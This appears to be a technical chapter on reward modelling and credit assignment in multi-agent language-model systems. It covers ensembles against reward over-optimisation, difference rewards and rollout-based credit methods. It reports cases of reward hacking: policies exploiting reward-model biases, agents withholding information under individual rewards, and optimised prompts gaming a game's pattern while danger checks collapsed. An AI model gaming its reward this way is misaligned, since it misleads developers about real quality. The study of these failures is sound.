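An ensemble uses several reward models and treats their disagreement as a warning. Suppose five models give a striking report scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all five give a plainer report 1.5. Averaging favours the striking report, 2.2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score favours the plainer one, 1.5 to −1. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the striking report gets 2.2 − 1.28, or 0.92, which is below the plainer report's 1.5, since identical scores have no variance to subtract.

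These rules only make sense if the scores share a common zero point, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't set one. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in a version of Gao's experiment, using ensembles of five models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, they saw no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the variance penalty. Averaging led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model.

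In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2 and reduced performance considerably. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further before quality falls, which is more useful than only restricting it.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for reward training with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. In best-of-N selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting model's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model was used for selection, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the reward-training seed, and 90% with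 an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

Even the separately pretrained reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The members of each ensemble all gave these changes higher scores, so no rule for combining the scores could have prevented them.

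Their data probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. In Coste's experiment, the labels came from a gold model, and the added errors were random. Separately trained models can disagree about random errors, but they tend to learn the same systematic ones. If raters of bus reports seldom notice that boardings and journeys are different units, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all miss it too. The owner would gain more from a model trained on different comparisons, or one given the searchers' notes, than from a sixth model that differs only in its random seed.

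### Pessimistic scores

The ensemble rules are examples of pessimism, which means giving an output less credit when its score is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects them:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The average is over the possible scores for one output, and a smaller β makes the formula more cautious. For the striking report above, the formula gives 2.06 when β is 10, 0.54 when it is 1, and −0.84 when it is 0.1. The result approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the lowest possible score as β shrinks towards zero. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus variance/(2β).

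Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the KL penalty's weight, so the developer has one less setting to tune. Their argument is purely theoretical, and that choice could be extreme in practice. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the formula would multiply the variance by 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-N selection with a multiple of 0.5. The formula also needs a realistic estimate of uncertainty. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%, not counting mistakes that all five share.

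Other pessimistic methods have mathematical guarantees but are hard to apply. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that their usual uncertainty estimates offer little practical guidance for modern language models.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for an ensemble by changing how the system selects an output. They prove that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an output that the reward model badly overrates. Their method sets a score threshold and picks at random among the outputs above it, with probabilities proportional to how far each score exceeds the threshold.

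The method chooses a threshold so that the average amount by which answers exceed it, counting answers below it as zero, equals a caution setting. For example, if four answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the caution setting is 0.1, the threshold is 0.4. The first two answers exceed it by 0.3 and 0.1, so the system returns the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Best-of-N would always return the first, even if its high score were a mistake.

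For a fixed caution setting, the method guarantees a level of quality however many candidates the system generates. In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of candidates, N, increased, while accuracy with the new method levelled off. The developer still has to tune the caution setting. Even with a cautious rule at each component, the system still needs a shared budget, since small moves at many components add up.

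### Fresh comparisons

The remaining control is to improve the reward model as the policy changes. After each round of training, raters compare the new policy's outputs, and the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons before continuing. If each round covers an equal share of *d*, Gao and colleagues predict that *k* rounds will add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. Each doubling of *k* would add the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight would help no more than going from one to two. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

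Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. In each round, a gold model compared answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score turned negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the methods they tried gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

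The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Continuing from the latest policy was risky because, once it had over-optimised, training against better reward models often failed to fix it, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The experiment used a policy with only 410 million parameters, so larger models may recover more easily, but keeping the original weights is an easy precaution.

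Fresh comparisons may also do better than the slow growth in Aouad's law suggests. Its proof assumes that nobody chooses the pairs using information about the outputs' values, but a new round concentrates on outputs that the current reward model rates highly. Errors in rating those outputs affect optimisation most. If training has made mismatched passenger counts common in the research system's reports, a new round will contain many of them.

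The owner should collect these comparisons from runs of the whole updated system. If the planner and the writer have both changed, testing the new writer with the old planner's questions will miss reports that only the new pair would produce. Similarly, if the writer is restarted from its original weights but the searcher keeps its over-optimised ones, the searcher can go on sending the writer distorted notes.

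## Choosing between shared and individual rewards

The owner still has to decide what reward each component gets, even if the judge's score is good. A shared reward gives all eight components the global reward, while individual rewards give each component a local reward for its own output, such as a point for every accurate figure in a searcher's notes. A shared reward gives every component the owner's goal, but it carries little information about what any one component did. Individual rewards are more informative, but a component can sometimes raise its own reward while making the report worse.

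### How much one score can teach

*On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves a limit on learning from a shared reward. In its simplest case, each of *n* components chooses between two actions. The right action earns a local reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the global reward is the average. The learner sees only this average and must find a set of actions that scores less than 0.05 below the best possible.

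The proof counts the policies the learner could end up with. The average can take *n* + 1 values, so *m* trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of scores. A deterministic learner always responds to the same sequence in the same way, so it has at most $(n+1)^m$ possible final policies.

Suppose a coin toss decides which action is right for each component. Any fixed policy will be right for about half of them, and the chance that it is right for at least 90% is no more than $e^{-0.32n}$. The chance that even one of the learner's possible final policies does this well is therefore at most $(n+1)^m e^{-0.32n}$. If that is below 1/4, there is at least one set of right actions that the learner fails to find. To avoid this, it needs

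$$m \ge \frac{0.32n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

The same limit holds, on average, for learners that act at random. The formula gives about 7 trials for 100 components and about 2,780 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights, where each trial takes a day. They write that learning might take on the order of 100,000 days, but this estimate ignores the formula's constant and logarithm. With both included, the lower bound is about seven and a half years, which is still far too long.

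For the research system's eight components, the bound is less than one trial, and for 53 components it is about four, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid a shared reward in a system of that size. But the bound is only a lower limit, and practical methods need many more trials because they must also handle noise. A coarse score also slows learning. If the learner saw only ten grades instead of the exact average, the minimum for 100 components would rise from 7 trials to 14.

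### Local rewards as information

If the learner can see every local reward, one trial is enough in this example, because any component that received 0 should switch to its other action. Noise increases the number of trials needed, but not by much. Suppose the right action earns 1 in 80% of trials and the wrong one in 20%, as in one of Bagnell and Ng's experiments. Each component tries both actions equally often and keeps the one that did better. By a standard bound, 43 tries of each action give at least a 95% chance that all of 100 components choose correctly. For 100,000 components, 81 tries of each are enough. All the components can experiment during the same trials, so a thousand times as many components need less than twice as many trials.

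Bagnell and Ng prove a more general version, in which the number of trials grows with the logarithm of *n*. The global reward must be the average of the local rewards, and each component may directly influence only a limited number of neighbours. The learner must know which neighbours these are and have a way of exploring that tries every local combination often enough. It uses the trials to estimate the local rewards and the components' effects on their neighbours, then calculates the joint policy with the highest global reward. This last step can require a great deal of computation, but it doesn't require additional trials.

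This method uses local rewards only as information about the total, so the theorem doesn't cover a system in which each component tries to maximise its own score. Bagnell and Ng also tried something close to that in a simulated computer network, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and the learner decides which machines to reboot. When they trained each component on rewards from its own neighbourhood, the number of examples needed stayed about the same as the network grew to more than 100 machines. With the global reward, it grew roughly in proportion to network size. The local method did well, but they point out that it isn't guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

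The research system doesn't meet the first condition of the theorem, because the quality of a report isn't the average quality of its notes. In the bus report, the searchers' average accuracy score would have been perfect because both found accurate figures, but together these figures produced a false finding.

### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked what reward each component should receive if it pursues only that reward. They required the reward to be aligned, meaning that a component can raise it only by also raising the global reward. They also required a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the reward depends mainly on the component's own actions.

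A shared reward is perfectly aligned, but its signal gets weaker as the system grows. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which tie employees' pay to the company's results. In a large company, employees can hardly see the effect of their own work on the share price.

The research system would have the same problem. Suppose a searcher's good work adds one topic to the report, while each other searcher's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of half a topic. Estimating the average score for one searcher's choice with a standard error of half a topic takes 4 runs with five searchers and 49 runs with fifty.

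The difference reward removes much of this noise. It is the global reward minus what the global reward would have been if the component had taken a fixed default action:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here *z* is what all the components did, $z_{-i}$ is what all of them except component *i* did, and $c_i$ is the default action for component *i*. The second term doesn't depend on what component *i* did, so any change in its action alters $D_i$ and *G* by the same amount, which makes the reward aligned. The other components affect both terms, so much of their influence cancels out.

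Suppose five searchers fetch topics 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The global reward is the number of distinct topics, which is 4. The default action is to fetch nothing.

| Searcher | Topic | Shared reward | One point for any topic | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Without searcher A, B would still cover topic 1, so A's difference reward is 0. If A switched to a fifth topic, the global reward would rise to 5 and A's difference reward would rise to 1. If each searcher instead earned one point for covering any topic, A would gain nothing by switching. A shared reward would rise for everyone, but the increase wouldn't show whether A's switch caused it.

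The choice of default changes the size of the rewards but not which action is best. If the default were to fetch topic 5, the five rewards would be −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The default still matters because it affects how much noise cancels out. Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a problem in which many people choose which nights of the week to visit a bar, and a night is less enjoyable if too few or too many come. An average default, which spread each person's visits evenly over the week, worked better than a default of staying at home. Both worked better than the shared reward, which was adequate for small groups but got much worse as the groups grew.

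Difference rewards have also outperformed selfish rewards. When each router sends data by the route that looks quickest, routers can create bottlenecks for one another. In earlier simulations by Wolpert and Tumer, routers with difference rewards had substantially higher throughput than the best possible version of this quickest-route method. Tumer and Agogino (2002) reported that, in a task where agents collect tokens, rewards of this family had a similar advantage over both the shared reward and simple extensions of single-agent learning.

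In these simulations, a program can calculate the global reward for any set of actions. The owner of the research system has only a learned judge, and Oliehoek notes in *AAMAS’21* that the reward function has to be quite accurate before taking differences makes sense. If the judge's scores for two reports have independent errors of 0.3, the difference between them has an error of about 0.42, which would hide a searcher's contribution of 0.1. The owner would also need to know what the report would have been like without that searcher. Methods such as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) and *COSAC* (2026) estimate such contributions in teams of language models.

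### When components have to change together

An aligned reward can still leave a system stuck with a worse result than it could achieve. Suppose a searcher sends its notes as prose, the writer expects prose, and the resulting report is worth 1. If both switched to tables, the report would be worth 2, but if only one switched, it would be worth 0. With prose as the default, a component that switches alone gets a difference reward of −1, so neither learns to switch. The shared reward also discourages switching alone, because it falls from 1 to 0. Both rewards discourage any change that makes the result worse by itself, even if it would improve the result when combined with another change.

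The difference reward sometimes gives no signal. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) describes a simulation in which several rovers must observe a point of interest at the same time. If the task needs three rovers and only one has arrived, the global reward is 0 with or without that rover, so its difference reward is also 0 and it learns nothing from having gone to the right place.

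One remedy, *D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016), adds imaginary copies of a component to stand in for missing partners, then divides the resulting increase in the global reward by the number of copies. If the point is worth 6, two imaginary partners raise the global reward from 0 to 6, and the lone rover receives 3. This reward encourages the rover to stay until real partners arrive.

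The method needs a formula for the global reward and must evaluate it several times for each component at every learning step. Dixit and colleagues replaced the formula with a learned model that gives extra credit to combinations it is unsure about. In their simulation, the learned model beat a neural-network approximation of the reward when observations required three rovers, and still beat it in tasks that required up to nine. But the imaginary partners are all copies of the rover, so they don't cover cases where a component needs a different kind of partner. For example, a searcher that switches to returning tables needs a writer that can read them, and adding more searchers wouldn't help.

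*A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) gives a more hopeful result for two components that have to switch together. In its model, the probability of an action grows or shrinks according to its payoff relative to the average. Colby and Tumer prove that when the best action has a below-average payoff, which happens if the partner rarely cooperates, a difference reward makes that action more probable at the next step than the shared reward does.

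The result is weaker than it sounds, because the difference reward can slow a decline without reversing it. Suppose the searcher and the writer each use tables 10% of the time. After one step, this falls to 2.4% with the shared reward and to 7.2% with Colby and Tumer's version of the difference reward. In this example, the decline is slower because Colby and Tumer add a constant to keep the payoffs positive, which makes the relative gap between good and bad payoffs smaller.

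The outcome depends more on how often the two components try the new method. Using tables raises the searcher's reward once the writer uses them more than a third of the time, and vice versa. A developer can get both components above that rate with demonstrations, or with a temporary bonus like the one that kept Kimi K2.5's orchestrator practising parallel work. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) proposes a bonus for coordinated exploration that doesn't require task-specific knowledge.

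### Language-model teams trained both ways

*s$^3$* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and individual rewards in teams of small language models. Each team had four copies of one model, with no leader or assigned roles. The agents worked in parallel and could message one another at any time, but they couldn't see each other's reasoning.

The shared reward was 0 if the team failed. If at least one agent succeeded, it was 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, which depended on how much of its token allowance the team had used. A successful team that used half of its allowance scored 0.875. Failed teams received no token penalty, because it would have rewarded them for giving up early. For each problem, eight teams made separate attempts, and training compared their scores in the same way as GRPO. Every token from every member of a team received the same credit. With individual rewards,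 each agent received credit only for its own success.

In one task, each of four agents held a private number from 1 to 99, and the team had to produce the numbers in order. In the other, the agents explored separate copies of a maze with 391 rooms and 27 possible exits. The table shows how often teams succeeded on new problems.

| Training | Pooling numbers | Searching the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
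| Shared reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | Not tested |
| Shared reward, no messages | Not tested | 70.3% |

Agents trained with individual rewards did badly at pooling numbers because they stopped sharing them. An agent needs its teammates' numbers to answer correctly, but sending its own number helps only the others. Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. Yet teams with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than other teams working on the same problem. The individual reward was therefore misaligned, since silence raised an agent's own reward but lowered the team's chance of success.

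The agents' written reasoning gives little sign that they withheld numbers on purpose. Among agents that never sent a message, only 1% of turns mentioned reward or credit, while 47% included a plan to send their number. Many read a teammate's message first, were distracted by their inbox, and then answered with guesses for the missing numbers. Reading before sending became more common when agents were trained with individual rewards and almost disappeared with the shared reward, where most teams settled on one broadcast from each agent. In most of the remaining failures, an agent received every number but put a wrong one in its answer.

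In the maze, any agent could find the exit alone, and messages helped the agents avoid repeating one another's work. Jha and colleagues conclude that individual and team success did not conflict, but their experiment doesn't fully establish this. With individual rewards, only the first agent to reach the exit received a reward, so an agent whose report helped a teammate get there could lose its own. The teams had also learned to share from demonstrations before reinforcement learning began, and were already succeeding 85% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that individual rewards didn't destroy an existing habit of sharing within 200 training updates, but it didn't test whether they could create that habit.

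Jha and colleagues then tested the trained models in larger teams. In the pooling task, the shared reward outperformed individual rewards by 81 percentage points with four agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. With sixteen, all methods struggled. One reason is that small errors accumulate. If each transfer of a number works 95% of the time, an agent will receive all the others' numbers in 86% of four-agent teams but only 46% of sixteen-agent teams. Each agent also has to read more messages with the same token allowance.

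The experiments covered two tasks, using small models and only one training run per condition. The large gap in the pooling task is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since the training records show how it arose. The near tie in the maze is less certain, because a second training run could move either figure by several points.

### When helping has a private cost

Much more capable models can also stop helping when their own payoff is too low. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a text game based on the economist Bengt Holmström's work on teams. An agent can collect a local reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to discover a danger that threatens its partner. In one version, the partner follows a script, and the agent's help always makes the team succeed. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a stated share.

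If the fee is 0.10, helping costs the agent 0.45, so it gains by helping only if its share is above 45%. The team as a whole gains at any share. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped with a share just below the break-even point, helped 69% of the time at that point, and always helped just above it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, even though it had calculated the payoffs correctly.

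A designer can't count on that generosity in other settings. In the full game, where the partner was another model instead of a script, Fable 5 looked for the danger in 56% of episodes when looking was free, but in only 6% when it carried a fee of 0.15. The models were also responding to payoffs described in a prompt, so the results don't show what they would learn from training on such rewards.

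A designer can fix the incentive by sharing only part of the reward. In the example, any share above 45% is enough. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest transfer of reward between agents that removes such a conflict. Companies have to keep these transfers small because money paid to one employee isn't available for another, but rewards in training are only numbers, so a developer can give all 53 components the full global reward. The reason to use a smaller share is that it leaves more weight on the component's own reward, which is less noisy.

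Some helpful behaviour is hard to learn even with a collective reward. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) studies actions that benefit others without their knowledge, such as leaving a parking space free for a neighbour. In the research system, one searcher might leave part of a limited archive quota for another, which would then get better results without seeing why.

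A high team score also doesn't prove that the components have learned to cooperate. Malenfant used an optimiser called GEPA to rewrite the prompts of a model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the score for the whole game. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the model's searches for danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The most attractive option in the game was always the dangerous one, and the new prompts exploited this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to 0% in another.

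### Matching the reward to the system

The success of the shared reward in *s$^3$* doesn't contradict Bagnell and Ng's theorem. For four components, their formula gives a bound below zero, which places no limit on learning. Each pooling model also trained on about 51,000 team attempts. The tests with teams of sixteen measured only whether habits learned in a team of four would carry over, so they don't show whether sixteen agents could learn from one shared score.

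The agents in *s$^3$* also shared weights. Bagnell and Ng's proof assumes that each component has its own right action to learn. Copies of one model, however, may all need to learn the same behavior, such as broadcasting a number once. Adding searchers makes the global reward noisier for each one, but it also gives every run more examples of the same policy. If the searchers' contributions add up, these effects cancel. Fifty searchers that share weights can therefore be much easier to train than fifty components with different jobs.

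Individual rewards failed in the pooling task for a different reason. They gave each agent a clearer signal about its own answer but left out how its messages affected the rest of the team. Bagnell and Ng's method avoids this problem by maximising the sum of the local rewards. A difference reward would also include the effect of an agent's messages on the team. If two agents had already shared their numbers, a third would earn credit for sharing its own, because the fourth would then have the complete set. But if only one had shared, a second message would still leave every agent short of at least one number, and its sender would get 0. Jha and colleagues didn't test difference rewards, so we don't know whether they would have helped.

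For the research system, the shared reward is a sensible starting point. The five searchers can share weights, so there are four policies to train: the planner, the searchers, the writer and the checker. The owner should consider difference rewards if the system gains many components with different jobs, or if each run takes so long that only a few are practical. Difference rewards are most useful when components can improve one at a time. If two components have to change together, the owner should first train them on examples of the new arrangement.

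Individual rewards are safe only when a component can't raise its own score by making the others' work worse. A reward for accurate figures doesn't meet this condition. The searcher that found 10 million journeys would earn the full reward even if it didn't mention that the figure counts journeys instead of boardings, and it might learn to leave out such details to save tokens. The owner can check for this by comparing runs of the same question. If a searcher's score often rises while the judge's score for the report falls, the owner should stop training on the searcher's score and keep it only as a diagnostic.

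## Measuring what each component contributed

With a shared reward, the owner of the research system knows that the bus report scored 1 instead of 2, but not which of the eight components lost the point. The most direct way to find out is to change one component's output, run everything after it again and compare the scores. This rerun is called a rollout, as is a complete run of the system. Rollouts take a lot of computation, so methods of credit assignment for teams of language models differ mainly in how many they need and what they use instead.

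### Training a local reward for each component

Optimas, a tuning method by Wu and colleagues, uses rollouts to train a local reward for each component, which then replaces most further rollouts. To collect training data for the writer, the developer runs the planner and the searchers once and saves their output. The writer produces two different drafts from that output. The developer runs the checker and the judge on each draft, several times if their results vary, and labels the draft with the higher average score as the better one. The reward model then learns from these pairs with the same loss used for human comparisons. The local rewards all share one language model, which had 8 billion parameters in the main experiments, but each component has its own final layer that outputs its score.

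The goal is an aligned local reward. If component *k* receives the input $x_k$ and could produce either $y$ or $y'$, its local reward $r_k$ should satisfy

$$r_k(x_k, y) \ge r_k(x_k, y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y']$$

where *R* is the global reward, averaged over what the later components might do. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal training achieves this. Suppose the chance that an output wins its comparison follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the expected global reward, times some constant, as its score. The local reward that minimises the loss then ranks outputs exactly as those expected rewards do. In effect, it predicts the final score at the moment the component finishes its work.

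These predictions go out of date as the system changes. If the writer learns to convert all passenger counts to the same unit, notes with mixed units do less harm, so the searchers' local reward penalizes these notes too heavily. The checker also starts to receive drafts unlike any in its training pairs. After each change, the developer collects a small batch of new pairs, mixes them with earlier ones and trains the local rewards a little further. The main experiments used 20 new inputs per batch.

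In each round, Optimas picks a component at random and changes it to raise its local reward. The change can be a new prompt, new weights, a different model or a different setting, such as the number of passages to retrieve. The developer then runs the whole system on held-out inputs and keeps the change only if the global reward rises.

This test limits the damage from a misaligned local reward, but the experiments used only 20 held-out inputs. If a system gets a quarter of its answers right, its measured accuracy on 20 questions has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Using the same questions before and after the change removes some of that noise. Still, one extra correct answer is enough for acceptance, so a developer who tries many changes will keep some that scored higher only by chance.

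### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems with three to five components each. In the table, "best alternative" means the highest score from any other tuning method or from no tuning. The measures differ between rows, but all run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Components | Before tuning | Best alternative | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Amazon products | 3 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
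| Answering medical questions | 4 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical records | 3 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Answering questions from several documents | 5 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 3 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

The Optimas paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline. But that figure compares Optimas with the untuned system for product recommendation, and with a tuning method that had made the system worse for code. Against the best alternative for each system, the average gain is about 10.6%. Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems, and it used slightly fewer full runs on average than the two competing prompt optimisers. Some of its leads are small. The Amazon test had 99 cases, so its lead there amounts to about two more correct recommendations.

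On new pairs, the local rewards picked the output with the better final result 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples, was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Newer models would probably do better, but this result is a good reason to compare an AI judge's component scores with real downstream results before training on them.

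A local reward aligned with the global reward also shares its faults. In the system that answers questions from several documents, one component's local reward came to favour short answers because the global measure penalised extra words. If the research system's judge overrates striking findings, a well-aligned reward for the writer will overrate them too.

### Improvements that need two changes

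Optimas improves one component at a time. Wu and colleagues prove that if each update finds the best setting for one component given all the others, and that setting is always unique, the system converges to a component-wise maximum. At that point, no change to a single component can raise the global reward, but changing two together still might.

The searcher and writer are at such a point because they would do better with tables, but only if both switched from prose. The searcher's local reward will correctly give tables a low score, because the current writer can't use them. If the searcher switched anyway, the test on held-out inputs would reject the change.

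A developer can address this by proposing joint changes, which alter two components at once. Testing one joint change for each of the research system's 28 pairs on 20 inputs would take 560 runs, compared with about 310 for the whole tuning of the Amazon system. Testing only the 16 pairs that exchange something directly would take 320. A system with 53 components doing different jobs has 1,378 pairs, which would take 27,560 runs. At that size, the developer has to use knowledge of the system to choose which joint changes to test, such as a new format for notes and a new prompt for the component that reads them.

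### Replacing one message and rerunning the rest

A developer can also measure the value of a message directly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3. The developer chooses a decision point, where one component is about to write a message, and restores the recorded run up to that moment. The component writes *n* alternative messages. From each one, the rest of the system finishes the task *c* times, and the developer averages the final rewards to get $\hat Q_j$ for alternative *j*. The credit for that alternative is its own average minus the average for the others:

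$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat Q_k$$

Suppose a searcher writes four versions of its notes on bus journeys, and each version goes through the writer, the checker and the judge four times. The version that states the unit clearly has an average score of 2. Two vague versions average 1.25 each, and one that mislabels the figure as boardings averages 1. Each version's credit is its average minus the mean of the other three averages. The clear version's credit is therefore 2 − 1.17, or +0.83, while the vague versions get −0.17 each and the mislabelled one gets −0.5. Training then makes the clear version more likely and the others less likely.

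All the alternatives come from the same policy, so the average of the others estimates what the component usually achieves from that point. Each alternative is left out of its own baseline because a good message would otherwise raise the average it is compared with. Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is unbiased, meaning its average over repeated trials equals the message's true gain over the component's usual output.

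The proof holds only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which component acts next. If a tool's result is truly random, the developer can instead draw a new one from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. The guarantee fails if anything outside the record affects the outcome, such as a web page in the research system that has changed since the original run, or an archive quota that a searcher has already used up. Optimas depends on the same condition when it labels its pairs, but its test on full runs can catch some of the resulting errors.

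### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose the final reward has variance σ² when the system continues from the same message many times. An average over *c* continuations then has variance σ²/*c*, and the average for the other *n* − 1 alternatives has variance σ²/((*n* − 1)*c*). The errors are independent, so their variances add up. Writing $B_u = nc$ for the number of rollouts at the decision point gives

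$$\text{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B_u(n-1)}$$

Suppose the owner has 16 rollouts and compares four alternatives at each decision point. With two decision points, each point gets 8 rollouts and the variance is 16σ²/24, or 0.67σ². With four, each point gets 4 rollouts and the variance doubles to 1.33σ². If reports score 1 or 2 equally often, σ is 0.5, so the typical error grows from 0.41 to 0.58.

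The variance doubles only because the number of alternatives stays at four. If the owner instead ran each alternative once and cut the number of alternatives from eight to four, the variance would rise only from 1.14σ² to 1.33σ², but there would be fewer messages to compare.

The formula contains no term for the number of components. In six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, Chen and colleagues observed variances between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted values. Credit can still be harder to measure in a larger system, because more decision points share the budget and each message may matter less to the result.

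To check whether the credits were usable, they split each alternative's rollouts into two halves and compared the resulting rankings. With four alternatives and four rollouts of each, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five agents and 0.01 for ten.

The last figure partly reflects the role they tested, so it doesn't show that credit assignment fails for every role in a ten-agent team. They always tested the opening role, which in the ten-agent chain is a reader that restates a mathematics problem. One restatement is usually about as good as another, so the true values of the alternatives had a variance of 0.003, compared with 0.077 for the opening role in the two-agent chain. The noise only doubled between the two chains. Raising the reader's correlation to 0.5 would take roughly 130 continuations of each alternative. The number of agents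 is also a poor predictor of the correlation, which was 0.46 for two agents that took two turns each but only 0.16 for a chain of three.

### Measured and predicted credit

Multi-agent training often uses a critic, a model that predicts how well a run will end, to avoid the computation that rollouts require. Chen and colleagues trained one on C3's own rollouts from the two-agent chain and compared both methods with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each alternative. Using four continuations, C3 reached a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while the critic reached 0.29. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score one could expect. Four times as much data didn't close the gap, but the critic was a small text encoder, and a larger model might do better. Optimas's local rewards are also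 predictions of this kind, but they come from a much larger language model.

The next test used the credits to train a two-agent team of 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics, with 8 rollouts per problem. On the MATH500 benchmark, C3 scored 82.8%. MAGRPO, which gives every message the same team score, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 69.3%. These scores are averages over five training runs, with each message limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 scored 89.5%, MAGRPO 89.0% and MAPPO 88.9%, while the untrained model scored 88.5%. Much of the gap at 512 tokens may therefore come from how well each method taught the agents to work within the tight limit. The shared score also carried a risk at the longer limit, where MAGRPO's accuracy had collapsed to 1.9% by the end of training. Its 89.0% comes from a saved version.

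C3 also required little computation in this small team. Generating two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs take 16. At the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

The research system would take much more compute to test. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, testing the planner takes 4 plans and 16 runs of the seven components after it, or 116 outputs. Each searcher takes 36 outputs, the writer 20 and the checker 4. Testing all eight components takes 320 outputs and 128 scores from the judge, compared with 8 outputs and one score for an ordinary run. A developer can reduce this somewhat by using one rollout for several decision points, as in the two-agent test.

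The number of reward evaluations C3 needs may explain why another group reached the opposite conclusion about it. *COSAC* compares credit methods in simulated teams that can use only a fixed number of these evaluations. In teams of every size from two to ten, C3 fell about twice as far short of the best possible reward as a shared score did. C3's credits were far more accurate than shared ones, but its extra evaluations left room for fewer updates. C3 also learned more slowly than the shared score in a four-agent team that answered science questions. Each paper favours its own method, so neither comparison is neutral. Together they suggest that C3 is worthwhile when scoring takes little compute, as it does for mathematics, and much less so when each score needs a judge that uses a lot of compute.

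### Removing a component and dividing the credit

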